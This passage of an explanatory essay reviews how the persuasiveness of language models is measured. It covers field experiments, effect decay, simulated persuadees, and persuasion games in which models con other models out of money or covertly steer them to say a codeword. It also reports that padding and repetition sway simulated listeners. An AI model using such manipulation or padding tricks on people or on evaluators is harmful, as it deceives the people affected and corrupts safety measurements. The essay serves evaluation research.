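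Exposure depends on who uses a model and how, so no persuasion test can measure it. A company whose chatbot people already talk to every day largely avoids the cost of recruiting an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six well-known chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A lasting change of 0.1 percentage points among that many people would be 121,000 people, twice the number the Meta campaign might win from 130 million adults. The 2026 study raises the related worry that someone could gain control of an assistant that people already rely on for political information.

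### What happened when campaigns knocked on doors

Political scientists have measured persuasion in real elections for years. Usually, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers later survey them along with voters the campaign left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 such experiments with nine that Kalla and Broockman ran with a canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Their best estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but it is based on less evidence.

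They attribute this to competing messages and party labels. By election day, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most can use a candidate's party to decide whom to prefer. Contact many months earlier often changes opinions immediately, but the change fades before the election. The same contact close to election day usually has no effect, even at first. Campaigns can persuade people in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. So *c* in the product above could be near zero for a choice between party candidates but well above zero for a referendum on cars.

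Multiplying a survey effect of 5 or 10 points by a factor near zero leaves very little, and a more persuasive model would add only slightly to it. This is a reason for caution about the experiments of Lin and colleagues, who measured preferences between candidates immediately after a conversation. It doesn't prove that models would fail too, because the campaigns in these studies used human canvassers and ordinary leaflets, and an average of zero can hide groups of voters who do respond.

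One canvassing organisation ran field experiments early in the election season to see which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on similar people. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes for president per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The early experiments were useful because they predicted who would still be persuadable near election day, which is what a validated test should do.

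A developer could use the field results as a benchmark by giving paid participants a script that had no effect in a real election. If the script produces a gain of 5 points in the survey, at least 5 points of a model's score on the same question might also disappear in a campaign. Testing several scripts that had different effects in the field would be most useful, because researchers could then check whether the survey ranks them in the same order as the field results.

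Surveys can predict real votes when respondents and voters have the same information. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their petition study, compared survey respondents' choices between invented applicants for Swiss citizenship with Swiss voters' decisions on real applicants in local referendums. The applicants' characteristics affected the survey choices and the votes to a similar degree. But the voters had received descriptions of the applicants, so the comparison didn't test whether people would see such information outside a survey. The result supports using surveys to measure how people weigh information, but it is weaker evidence on whether a change of opinion lasts through a campaign.

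Field data have their own weakness, since researchers often know whom a campaign targeted but not who noticed. Economists correct for this with a persuasion rate, which *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of rhetoric that blames political opponents, takes from DellaVigna and Gentzkow. In simplified form it is

*f* = (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

where *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of people who act as the persuader wants in the treated and control groups, *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares who met the message, and *y*₀ is the share who would have acted that way anyway. If support for the car ban is 52 per cent where an advertisement ran and 51 per cent elsewhere, and 40 per cent of people saw it in the first area and nobody in the second, then *f* = 0.01 / 0.4 × 1 / 0.49, or about 5 per cent. So the advertisement won over about one in twenty of the people who saw it and weren't already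 in favour.

The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have been exposed. *Blameocracy* estimates a rate of 0.94 per cent if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and about 9.45 per cent if it reached only a tenth of them. A survey experiment avoids this problem because the researcher knows exactly who was exposed.

### What remains after ten months

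In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back the participants from their contest between models and human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation, in points | Effect after 5–10 months, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
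| Language models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About 14 per cent of the models' effect remained and about 5 per cent of people's, though the intervals are wide enough that the two shares may not differ. The models' lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). Their lead over canvassers in donations shrank from 14.7 points of the bonus to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0), so it was no longer detectable.

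The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, and almost a third of participants didn't return for it. But participants returned at similar rates whether a model or a human had tried to persuade them, so dropout probably doesn't explain the models' remaining lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to careless answers or demand effects. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but we still can't tell what the other 11 points were, because an opinion that someone sincerely held and later abandoned looks the same in the data as a polite answer. A second survey a few days after the conversation would help distinguish them, since politeness should fade sooner than a real opinion.

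These participants also spent the months between the surveys reading the news and talking to other people. The follow-up therefore measures the combined effect of competing messages and forgetting, and it gives a rough estimate of about 0.15 for *c* × *d* on British policy issues, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.26. This product would probably be lower for an issue at the centre of an election campaign.

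Opinion change doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points in five weeks, so 57 per cent remained. If the effect had kept shrinking by 43 per cent every five weeks, less than 1 per cent would remain after ten months. The larger share of the effect that remained in the British follow-up suggests that much of the change disappears early and a small remainder persists, although the two studies used different issues and models.

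The timing of a follow-up can therefore change the result. A test five weeks later might show that more than half of the effect remains, and a test ten months later that most of it has vanished, and both could be correct. The ranking of two models could also reverse between an early measurement and a late one if one model makes a vivid first impression and the other gives people reasons they remember.

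Repetition might make up for some of the decay. As Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note, researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over several. If each conversation adds *E* points and a fraction *r* of the total remains until the next one, the effect approaches

*E* / (1 − *r*)

If each monthly conversation moves opinion by 5 points and half of the effect remains after a month, the total shift is 5 points, then 7.5, then 8.75, and levels off at 10. This assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first. It may add less because the model runs out of new arguments, or because people learn to distrust it, as they seem to have done in the quiz where Claude often argued for wrong answers. It may add more if people come to trust a chatbot they use every day. All the experiments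 described here measure the effect of one conversation on an issue, so they can't show which of these happens.

### Counting likes

Social media offers a cheaper way to study real audiences, because platforms record how people respond to millions of messages. For *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected 180 million tweets that companies posted between 2007 and January 2023. They used these to build about 1.58 million pairs. Most pairs contained two tweets from the same account, posted no more than 45 days apart, with similar content but very different numbers of likes.

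The pairs work as a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher set up. If two posts share the same sender, followers and period, the wording or picture might explain why one did better. Singh and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the more popular post and rewrite the unpopular one to resemble it. A small model trained on such pairs did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the researchers describe as 13 to 100 times larger.

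This was an early attempt to measure persuasion at scale with people who weren't in a study, and pairing posts from the same account removes some obvious problems, such as famous companies getting more likes. But the two posts may not reach the same number of people. Suppose 10,000 people see the first post and 200 like it, while 50,000 see the second because a celebrity shared it, and 400 like it. The second post gets twice as many likes, but from only 0.8 per cent of its viewers, compared with 2 per cent for the first. A persuasion test needs to separate how people respond to a message from how many people see it, and a count of likes combines the two.

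Choosing pairs by their results creates another problem. If likes depend partly on luck, the pairs with the biggest differences in likes will contain many lucky posts, and a model trained on these pairs will learn some patterns that have nothing to do with the wording.

Even if every post reached the same audience, a like doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. People who already love a brand of coffee are probably the most likely to like a post about it. In the petition experiments, too, the conversations raised signing mainly among existing supporters. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* reports that political campaigns without money for proper testing treat engagement as a sign of persuasion, although a popular advertisement may appeal only to people who already agree with it. Swayable sells tests of advertisements, so it has an interest in this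 conclusion. A post could also persuade many people who would be embarrassed to like it in public.

Likes are reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that a model can write posts a company's followers enjoy. To connect likes with persuasion, researchers would need to show the same posts to randomly chosen people and check whether the posts with more likes change more opinions.

### People who can leave the conversation

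Another criticism is that opinion change shortly after a conversation is too narrow a measure, however precisely researchers estimate it. Wardle, Brown and Scales make this criticism in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (*Media and Communication*, July 2026), which defines persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and can include lasting changes in belief, behaviour and how people look for information. In Messick's terms, a single rating after a chat under-represents that construct.

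Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from the earlier conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues to find out why some people resisted the chatbot. Some participants treated it as a gullible person who believed whatever official sources told it. Others thought liberals had programmed it, or refused to argue with "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues conclude that people's ideas about what a chatbot is and whose side it is on may affect persuasion as much as its arguments do, and that most experiments don't measure these ideas.

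They also argue that a randomised experiment can't control the treatment, because the model writes something different to every participant. This objection goes too far, because random assignment still gives a sound estimate of the average effect of a given model with a given prompt, even if no two conversations are alike. The researchers accept that such experiments remain essential and want other methods used alongside them.

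Their concern about angry participants is harder to dismiss. An average effect of 10 points could mean that most people moved towards the model's position and a few moved away from it. Quotations can't show how common this is, but a researcher could check whether more people move sharply away from that position after a persuasive conversation than after one on an unrelated topic.

Payment also gave those participants a reason to continue that most people lack. Outside a paid study, someone who dislikes talking to machines closes the window after the first message or never opens it. Surveys may therefore greatly overstate how many people would choose to talk to a chatbot. They may also understate its effect on those who would, if reluctant participants lower the average. Hackenburg and colleagues admit that the 14-minute conversations in their contest would be hard to reproduce without payment.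 Wardle and colleagues also note that nearly all of this research took place in English and in rich countries.

A field experiment would answer many of these questions, but experiments with language models on people who haven't signed up for a study are rare and raise ethical problems. In one, which Wardle and colleagues call unethical, researchers secretly used chatbots to argue with members of ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from OpenAI's test, against the forum's rules. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A campaign could therefore run a field experiment openly, with people who agree to chat.

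Offering the chatbot to half the residents of a city and comparing them with the other half would require an impossibly large sample. In the invented referendum, the chatbot changes support by only 0.034 percentage points across all residents, so detecting the effect reliably would take about 35 million people in each group. A far more efficient design would invite everyone and then randomly assign those who start chatting to either a persuasive conversation or one about something else. Among these people, the effect on polling day would be 12 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7 points, and about 14,000 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The campaign could measure exposure separately by counting how many invited residents wrote a message.

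## Simulated listeners and persuasion games

Even the efficient version of that field experiment needs about 28,000 people who are willing to chat. Developers with a release date can seldom wait to recruit that many, so many researchers use a second language model as the persuadee. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review led by Kamile Dementaviciute, covers 30 automated methods from 27 papers and gives cost, speed and ethics as the reasons for not using human participants. It would be unethical to test a model's skill at fraud on a thousand strangers, but researchers can test it on another model.

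Most of these tests follow the same steps. The researcher prompts the persuader with a goal, such as winning agreement to a car ban, and the persuadee with a description of its role. The two models exchange messages for a set number of turns, often between one and ten. The researcher then asks the persuadee for its opinion again, checks the conversation against a rule, such as whether the persuadee agreed to pay, or has a third model judge the conversation.

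### A persuadee that reports its own opinion

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known tests of this kind. The persuadee first states its view of a claim and rates its support from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own view. In the long version, the persuader can send up to four messages, and the persuadee gives a new score after each one and a final score at the end. The claims include 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions.

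Using five models in both roles requires about 24,000 conversations for the opinion claims alone. The same number of conversations with people would cost about $57,000, at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues calculated for Prolific.

If *s*₀ is the persuadee's first score and *s*₁ its last, the normalised change is

(*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (5 − *s*₀) if the score rises, and (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*s*₀ − 1) if it falls.

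| First score | Last score | Change in points | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |

The formula divides each change by how far the persuadee could have moved, so moving a supporter from 4 to 5 counts for more than turning an opponent into a supporter. For each claim, Bozdag and colleagues gave all persuaders the same opening message and score from the persuadee, so this doesn't favour one persuader over another. But it makes persuadees that start from different positions harder to compare.

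Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and roughly 30 per cent more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. To check the scores, 12 graduate students read 125 of the conversations and judged from the persuadee's messages whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgements matched the persuadee's own scores 76 per cent of the time (kappa = .63), so the scores mostly fit what the persuadee wrote. This check provides no evidence about whether the same arguments would have changed a person's stance.

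The comparison with people rests on much less evidence. Bozdag and colleagues note that their test ranks three Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's experiment with human participants, but two random orderings of three models would match one time in six.

Some of the reported changes of opinion are also hard to interpret. One persuadee, Llama-3.3-70B, reported "completely supporting" the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach. Its message, however, was that the claim could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a joke and followed by the facts. Bozdag and colleagues call this "fake" persuasion. To look for it, they also asked persuadees to pick their stance from a list of worded options. The two answers fell on the same side more than 90 per cent of the time in most settings, but only 69 per cent of the time for Llama-3.3-70B on false claims.

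A persuadee's opinion may also be too unstable to measure a change from. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for its opinion five more times, its starting score differed from the average of the repeats by 1.13 points, on a scale that spans only four points. For the larger models, the difference was 0.3 to 0.5 points.

### Games with a winner

OpenAI's two games don't rely on self-reported opinions. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without noticing. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapts both games for a comparison of nine automated methods. In its version of MakeMePay, the con artist gets up to ten rounds, and its score is the average donation, from $0 to $100. In its version of MakeMeSay,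 software checks the other model's messages for the codeword, and a judge model decides whether the other model had caught on.

Success in MakeMePay is a form of compliance. The persuadee gives away money that doesn't exist, and how readily it does so depends on how the researcher has described its role. Describing it as a generous millionaire, for example, would presumably raise every con artist's score. In the Save the Children experiment, by contrast, people gave up real money, though only part of a £1 bonus.

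A model can win MakeMeSay without changing the persuadee's mind. If the codeword is "bridge", the model can ask how people in an old town might have crossed the river, and the persuadee says the word without forming any new belief. O'Keefe's account of persuasion includes a change in mental state, so a win here is better evidence of covert steering than of persuasion. Steering is worth measuring, since a scammer may want someone to mention a bank or a birthday, but a high score is weak evidence that the model could win an argument about car bans. Bozdag and colleagues similarly think both games depend too much on their particular scenarios to generalise well.

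Persuasion games seem more valid when the concern is models persuading other models. Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve refunds, and a hostile model tries to talk it into paying. The persuadee is then the actual target, so the game's validity doesn't depend on it resembling a person. MakeMePay is fairly close to a sample of the hostile model's task, provided the persuadee is the model the company uses and has similar instructions.

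A game can also have rules about what counts as a good move. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on British politics under a formal theory of argument. Software tracked each debater's claims, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models, each in three set-ups. Crowdworkers also read excerpts and made 9,702 judgements of which debater was more persuasive.

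Crowdworkers ranked all nine model set-ups above the best student, who came tenth. When ranked by debates won, the models fell substantially and the students were competitive. This fits the suspicion that ratings reward fluency. But the game may reward stubbornness, since a debater who never concedes can't lose. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so a model might argue well and still give in too soon. Each student also took part in only about six debates, which is little evidence for ranking them.

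### Padding that persuades

A simulated persuadee can stand in for people only if it responds to content roughly as they do. *Reasoning or Rambling?* gives reason to doubt that it does. In its experiments, the persuadee first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the persuader then argued for a particular wrong answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers varied whether the persuadee saw this text and what replaced it. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

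| Text shown with the persuader's argument | Persuadee switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The persuader's reasoning added 19.5 points, and meaningless padding added 16.0, or 82 per cent as much. The effect of padding grew with its length. The persuadee's rate was about the same with twenty tokens of padding as with none (47.0 per cent), but rose to 67.8 per cent with a thousand.

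The researchers conclude that both length and repetition persuade, but their results support the claim about length better than the claim about repetition. In a further test, they kept the total length at 362 tokens and filled most of it with padding. Stating the conclusion once helped, giving a rate of about 73 per cent, but stating it ten times did no better.

The content of the reasoning still mattered, because substituting another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than including none. The researchers attributed this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the substituted reasoning could have shown that the answer was wrong, since the persuader had to defend a wrong answer and the reasoning came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably the more capable model.

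The padding may not have persuaded the model. A long run of junk might instead make a small model worse at identifying the right answer. The persuadee would then choose all the wrong answers more often, including those nobody had argued for. Comparing its choices with and without an argument could reveal this. The correct answer was also always option A and the target always option D. When the researchers swapped them, the pattern across models held but the rates changed. The substitution results come from a single pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each.

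People may favour long messages too, but hardly because of length itself. Someone who read an argument about car bans followed by 362 random tokens would assume the tokens were an error. When people read a longer message, it usually contains more claims. A simulated persuadee might therefore match people in favouring longer messages, but stop matching them once a developer uses it to train a persuader, because the persuader could learn to write filler.

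Results also depend on the persuadee's settings. Several models in the study could answer with or without reasoning first. They gave in less often when they reasoned, by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader hid its reasoning and 10.4 points when it didn't. There is no theory for deciding which setting is more like a person.

### Following belief through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a persuadee that changes its mind as people do. In their framework, PersuasionTrace, people rate their belief after every message, not just at the end. In most of the experiments, GPT-5 sent each participant four messages.

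The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how the person's belief changed over the conversation. In one group of 44 people, belief barely changed, moving by an average of 0.04 of the full scale. In the other 40, it moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then partly reversed. The overall average of 0.23 describes hardly anyone in either group. However, the researchers acknowledge that the split depends largely on how far people moved overall, and sorting any set of people that way will produce movers and non-movers.

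Moore and colleagues' simulated persuadee keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability for each. For example, the belief that social media make people stupid might depend on the belief that short videos reduce attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects and how strongly. A fixed rule then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. They compared this with two ordinary simulators. One was a language model told to play the persuadee, and the other also had the network described in its prompt.

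| | Bayesian persuadee | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with network in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting real participants | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Extra movement from a bare restatement | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |

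The first row gives the headline result, a human-likeness score that looks impressive. GPT-5.4 assigned this score after reading each conversation along with the belief ratings, so it measures how human the conversation looks to a language model, much as a persuasiveness rating measures how persuasive a message looks.

The second row comes closer to what a developer needs. Moore and colleagues took 76 people who had discussed one claim, gave each simulator the same starting beliefs, and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from the same position. The three simulators were almost equally accurate. All did slightly better than predictions based on other people, but this is easier than it sounds, because individuals vary a lot and a simulator that always predicted an average change could do well. Moore and colleagues treat this result as a pilot.

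For the third row, they compared how far each simulator moved when GPT-5 argued for a claim and when it argued against it. When GPT-5 argued for letting felons vote, the simulator with the network in its prompt went from almost no support to 0.93. When the same simulator started as a near-certain supporter and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move. A test with this simulator would partly measure which side the persuader had been given.

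In the last row, the persuader only repeated in every turn that the claim was true, or false. Both ordinary simulators moved further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, one simulator stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments but moved to 0.92 after the bare restatements.

Moore and colleagues assume that restating a claim isn't persuasion and that a good simulator should resist it. They didn't test this assumption on people, and Dalmiere and colleagues' participants changed their views about as much after one sentence as after GPT-4's arguments. The Bayesian persuadee resists restatements largely because its designers built it to respond to relevant evidence, which may only be how people should behave rather than how they do.

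The choice of simulator also changed which persuader won. Ranked against five leading models, the restatement came first with one ordinary simulator, second with the other and last with the Bayesian persuadee. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the Bayesian persuadee than with the other two. At least two of these three rankings must differ from the ranking that real people would produce, and the data don't show which.

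### When a model persuades itself

Some tests use one model in both roles. Bozdag and colleagues included such pairs in their grid, where every model met every other. The trouble starts when a developer reports only the score of a model against itself. Suppose an old and a new model have these normalised changes, which are invented:

| Persuader | Old model as persuadee | New model as persuadee |
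|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New model | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The new model scores 0.1 higher than the old one as persuader, whichever of the two it is trying to persuade. It is also harder to persuade, which lowers any persuader's score against it by 0.2. If each model plays against itself, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the developer would report that persuasiveness had declined. This could easily happen in practice, because *Reasoning or Rambling?* found that models with visible reasoning were both more persuasive and harder to persuade.

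A model also shares its knowledge and habits with its copy. It may offer the same reasons that would sway it, or make a factual error that its copy can't detect. Either would raise the score without making the model any better at persuading people.

Two models can also confuse the roles of persuader and persuadee. In the test by Bozdag and colleagues, agreement with false claims often dropped when the researchers reminded the persuadee of the claim and asked for a final decision. They think that strong persuadees had changed the positions of weak persuaders during the conversation, and then reported agreeing with persuaders who were now arguing for something else.

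The usual remedy is to keep the persuadee fixed. Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee in every test that needed one and did not include it among the 15 models they compared. They repeated two tests with a small Claude model as the persuadee. The new rankings correlated .77 and .83 with the old ones, so the choice of persuadee affected the rankings somewhat but not enormously.

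The simulated listener's persona may matter more. In a test where models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, the model rankings for two personas correlated at −.30. With only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.70 to .25, so the rankings may be unrelated rather than opposed. Either way, averaging over the two personas hides that different models did well with each.

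### What a check against people has to show

Researchers have validated only some of the automated methods with people. In the review, Dementaviciute and colleagues report that agreement with people was strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Scoring an argument is easier because a model trained on millions of human judgements of texts can predict another one. Measuring persuasion requires the second kind of method, for which the evidence is weaker.

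A convincing check would compare simulated and human opinion change for the same messages. Human experiments already provide some results that a good simulator should reproduce. For example, banning facts should weaken the persuader far more than making it concise does. A simulator would fail if it were persuaded just as much without facts, or if its opinion shifted ten points after an unrelated chat about cats and dogs. Passing would be weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models may have been trained on these papers and could repeat the published results. The check therefore needs unpublished experiments.

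Validating a simulated persuadee also requires enough persuaders, because with only three models, its ranking could easily match the human one by chance. The simulator should predict human results better than a much simpler measure does. For example, the number of claims predicted the results of the contest between models and human persuaders well, so a simulated persuadee that did no better would have no advantage over counting claims.

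As in the petition experiments, noise in the human data limits how high the correlation can be. If the measured effects of individual messages have a reliability of .50, even a perfect simulator would correlate only about .71 with them (the square root of .50). A correlation of .60 could then be excellent, but it would be disappointing if the reliability were .95. Readers therefore can't judge a reported correlation unless researchers also report the reliability of the human data.

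The hardest problem is that simulated persuadees are most attractive for tests that nobody can run on people, such as fraud or dangerous medical lies. A developer has to validate the simulator on harmless topics and hope that it is also accurate on harmful ones. A version of MakeMePay could narrow this gap by using volunteers who know that some of the people they meet will try to cheat them, and who can lose part of a small bonus. The volunteers would be more suspicious than real victims. But if the con artists who took the most from the simulated persuadee also took the most from the volunteers, developers would have at least some reason to trust the simulator's results on tests that can't be run on people.

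## Whether different persuasion tests agree

Nobody has collected the human data needed to validate most automated persuasion tests. Checking whether the tests agree takes far fewer resources. Agreement alone wouldn't show that they measure persuasion, but if reliable tests rank the same models differently, they can't all be measuring the same thing.

### Nine tests on fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen language models, from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models of 2026. They chose tests whose public code they could get to work, and left out tournaments because a model's score in one depends on which other models take part. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a test needed one.

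| Test | What the model has to do | Basis of the score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a claim about politics or society | Change in the persuadee's stated support | .90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | Judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | .65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | .63 |
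| Rewrite Text | Make a human text sound more persuasive | Small model trained on human ratings | .58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | Judge's rating of the attempt | .50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword unawares | Share of games won | .58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Average donation | −.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the persuadee gives that answer | −.57 |
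| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other models | Shift in the other models' answers | not calculated |

The first five tests call for what Dementaviciute and colleagues class as rational persuasion, and the last four require manipulation. The distinction is not sharp, because the prompt for Benign Request gives the model a list of fifteen optional manipulative strategies.

Each test has its own scale, so the researchers compared the models' rankings. Eight of the nine tests were reliable, and the average rank correlation between pairs of those eight was only .25, with a high of .73. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

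The ninth test, Mislead Debate, was too unreliable to include in most of the analysis, at least partly because the researchers capped each message at 512 tokens. When they removed the cap, reliability rose from .74 to .93, but the new ranking correlated only .21 with the old one. Removing the cap therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different test would.

Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was .35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and zero among the five they reached through developers' services, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Tests usually agree less when the models are closer in ability, and an average based on five models could look quite different with another five. Still, the lack of agreement matters because developers and regulators mostly want to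 compare the strongest models.

Persuasion tests can give very different scores and still produce similar rankings. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) reports that a model using a simple persuasion prompt succeeded 99 per cent of the time on one benchmark, about 80 per cent on two others and 20 per cent on a fourth, which the researchers had designed to be harder. A success rate therefore means little without the name of the test. However, the most elaborate of three prompting methods ranked first on all four benchmarks. These were three ways of prompting one model, which are easier to rank consistently than fifteen different models.

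### Correcting for noise

As in the petition experiments, random error can hide agreement between two measures. Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = *ρ* / √(*r*ₐ*r*ᵦ)

where *ρ* is the observed correlation and *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the reliabilities of the two tests. For example, Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated .56. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the lower end of the interval for each reliability, which gives the largest correction. For these two tests the lower ends were .95 and .72, so the corrected correlation is .56 / √(.95 × .72) = .56 / .83 = .68.

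Reduce Meat was the least reliable of the eight tests, so the correction usually makes less difference for the others. It raised the average correlation only from .25 to .29. If noise were the main reason the tests disagreed, the corrected figure would be much higher. Researchers often expect two measures of the same construct to correlate at .70 or above. Noise would reduce a true correlation of .70 to .25 only if the tests had reliabilities of about .36, and these eight had reliabilities between .82 and .99.

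The researchers estimated reliability by splitting each test's items into random halves and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. This method captures noise from the choice of items but not from the choice of persuadee. If we count the persuadee as another source of noise and give every test a reliability of .77, the lower of the two correlations from the reruns with a different persuadee, the corrected average would be .33, which is still low.

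The correction also can't remove the uncertainty from testing only fifteen models. The interval for the average correlation runs from .00 to .50, so another fifteen models might have produced moderate agreement. A correction of the same size would raise even .50 to only about .58, so strong agreement is unlikely, at least for these versions of the tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues changed prompts, limits and persuadees to make the tests comparable, and didn't rerun any test in its full original form.

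Tests that share a persuadee and a judge would normally agree more, because measures that use similar methods correlate partly through the shared method, as Campbell and Fiske argued. But a persuadee as weak as GPT-4.1-mini may be persuaded by any competent persuader, which would hide differences between the best ones.

### When a model declines the task

A model that refuses to argue usually persuades nobody. Its score then depends on two things, which we can write as

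*S* = *w* × *a*

where *w* is its willingness, the share of tasks it attempts, and *a* is its ability, the share of those attempts that succeed. This works in the same way as the failures to stay on topic that lowered small models' scores in the experiments on political messages, except that here the most capable models often lose the most.

Researchers have no common rule for scoring refusals. Seven of the nine tests come from academic papers, and five of those papers don't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion, then repeated the analysis without refusals and empty replies. The average correlation between tests rose from .25 to .34. Nearly all of the change came from MakeMeSay and MakeMePay. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Refusals might have mattered much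 more, or hardly at all, in a different sample of models.

These figures include only open refusals, which software can detect from the first words of a reply or a signal from the provider. A model can also decline by doing a different task. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to support. Counting both kinds, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B declined least often, in 12 per cent of paragraphs, and Claude Fable 5.1 most often, in 84 per cent. How often a model declined largely determined its ranking, and models that declined more tended to score lower (a correlation of −.81).

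Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false claim changed the ranking completely. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. If declined paragraphs never persuade, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score would be about .36 × .91 = .33, while a model with median success that declined 12 per cent of the time would score .88 × .63 = .55. The second model would look far more dangerous, although GPT-5.6 Sol persuades more often when it tries. Excluding declined paragraphs also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −.26 to .38.

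Success on genuine attempts is still an imperfect measure of ability, because models differ in which claims they attempt. Suppose one model will misstate the birthplace of an obscure footballer but not the capital of France, while another will misstate both. The first would have the higher success rate because its falsehoods are easier to believe. Comparing models only on claims that all of them argued would be fairer, but would leave few claims if some models decline most of the time. Testing versions without safety training, as OpenAI did with o1, avoids the problem, but outside researchers rarely have access to such versions.

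### Measuring willingness directly

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is willing to persuade, so it counts attempts rather than changes of mind. Its 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers told a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a second model judged whether each message tried to do so.

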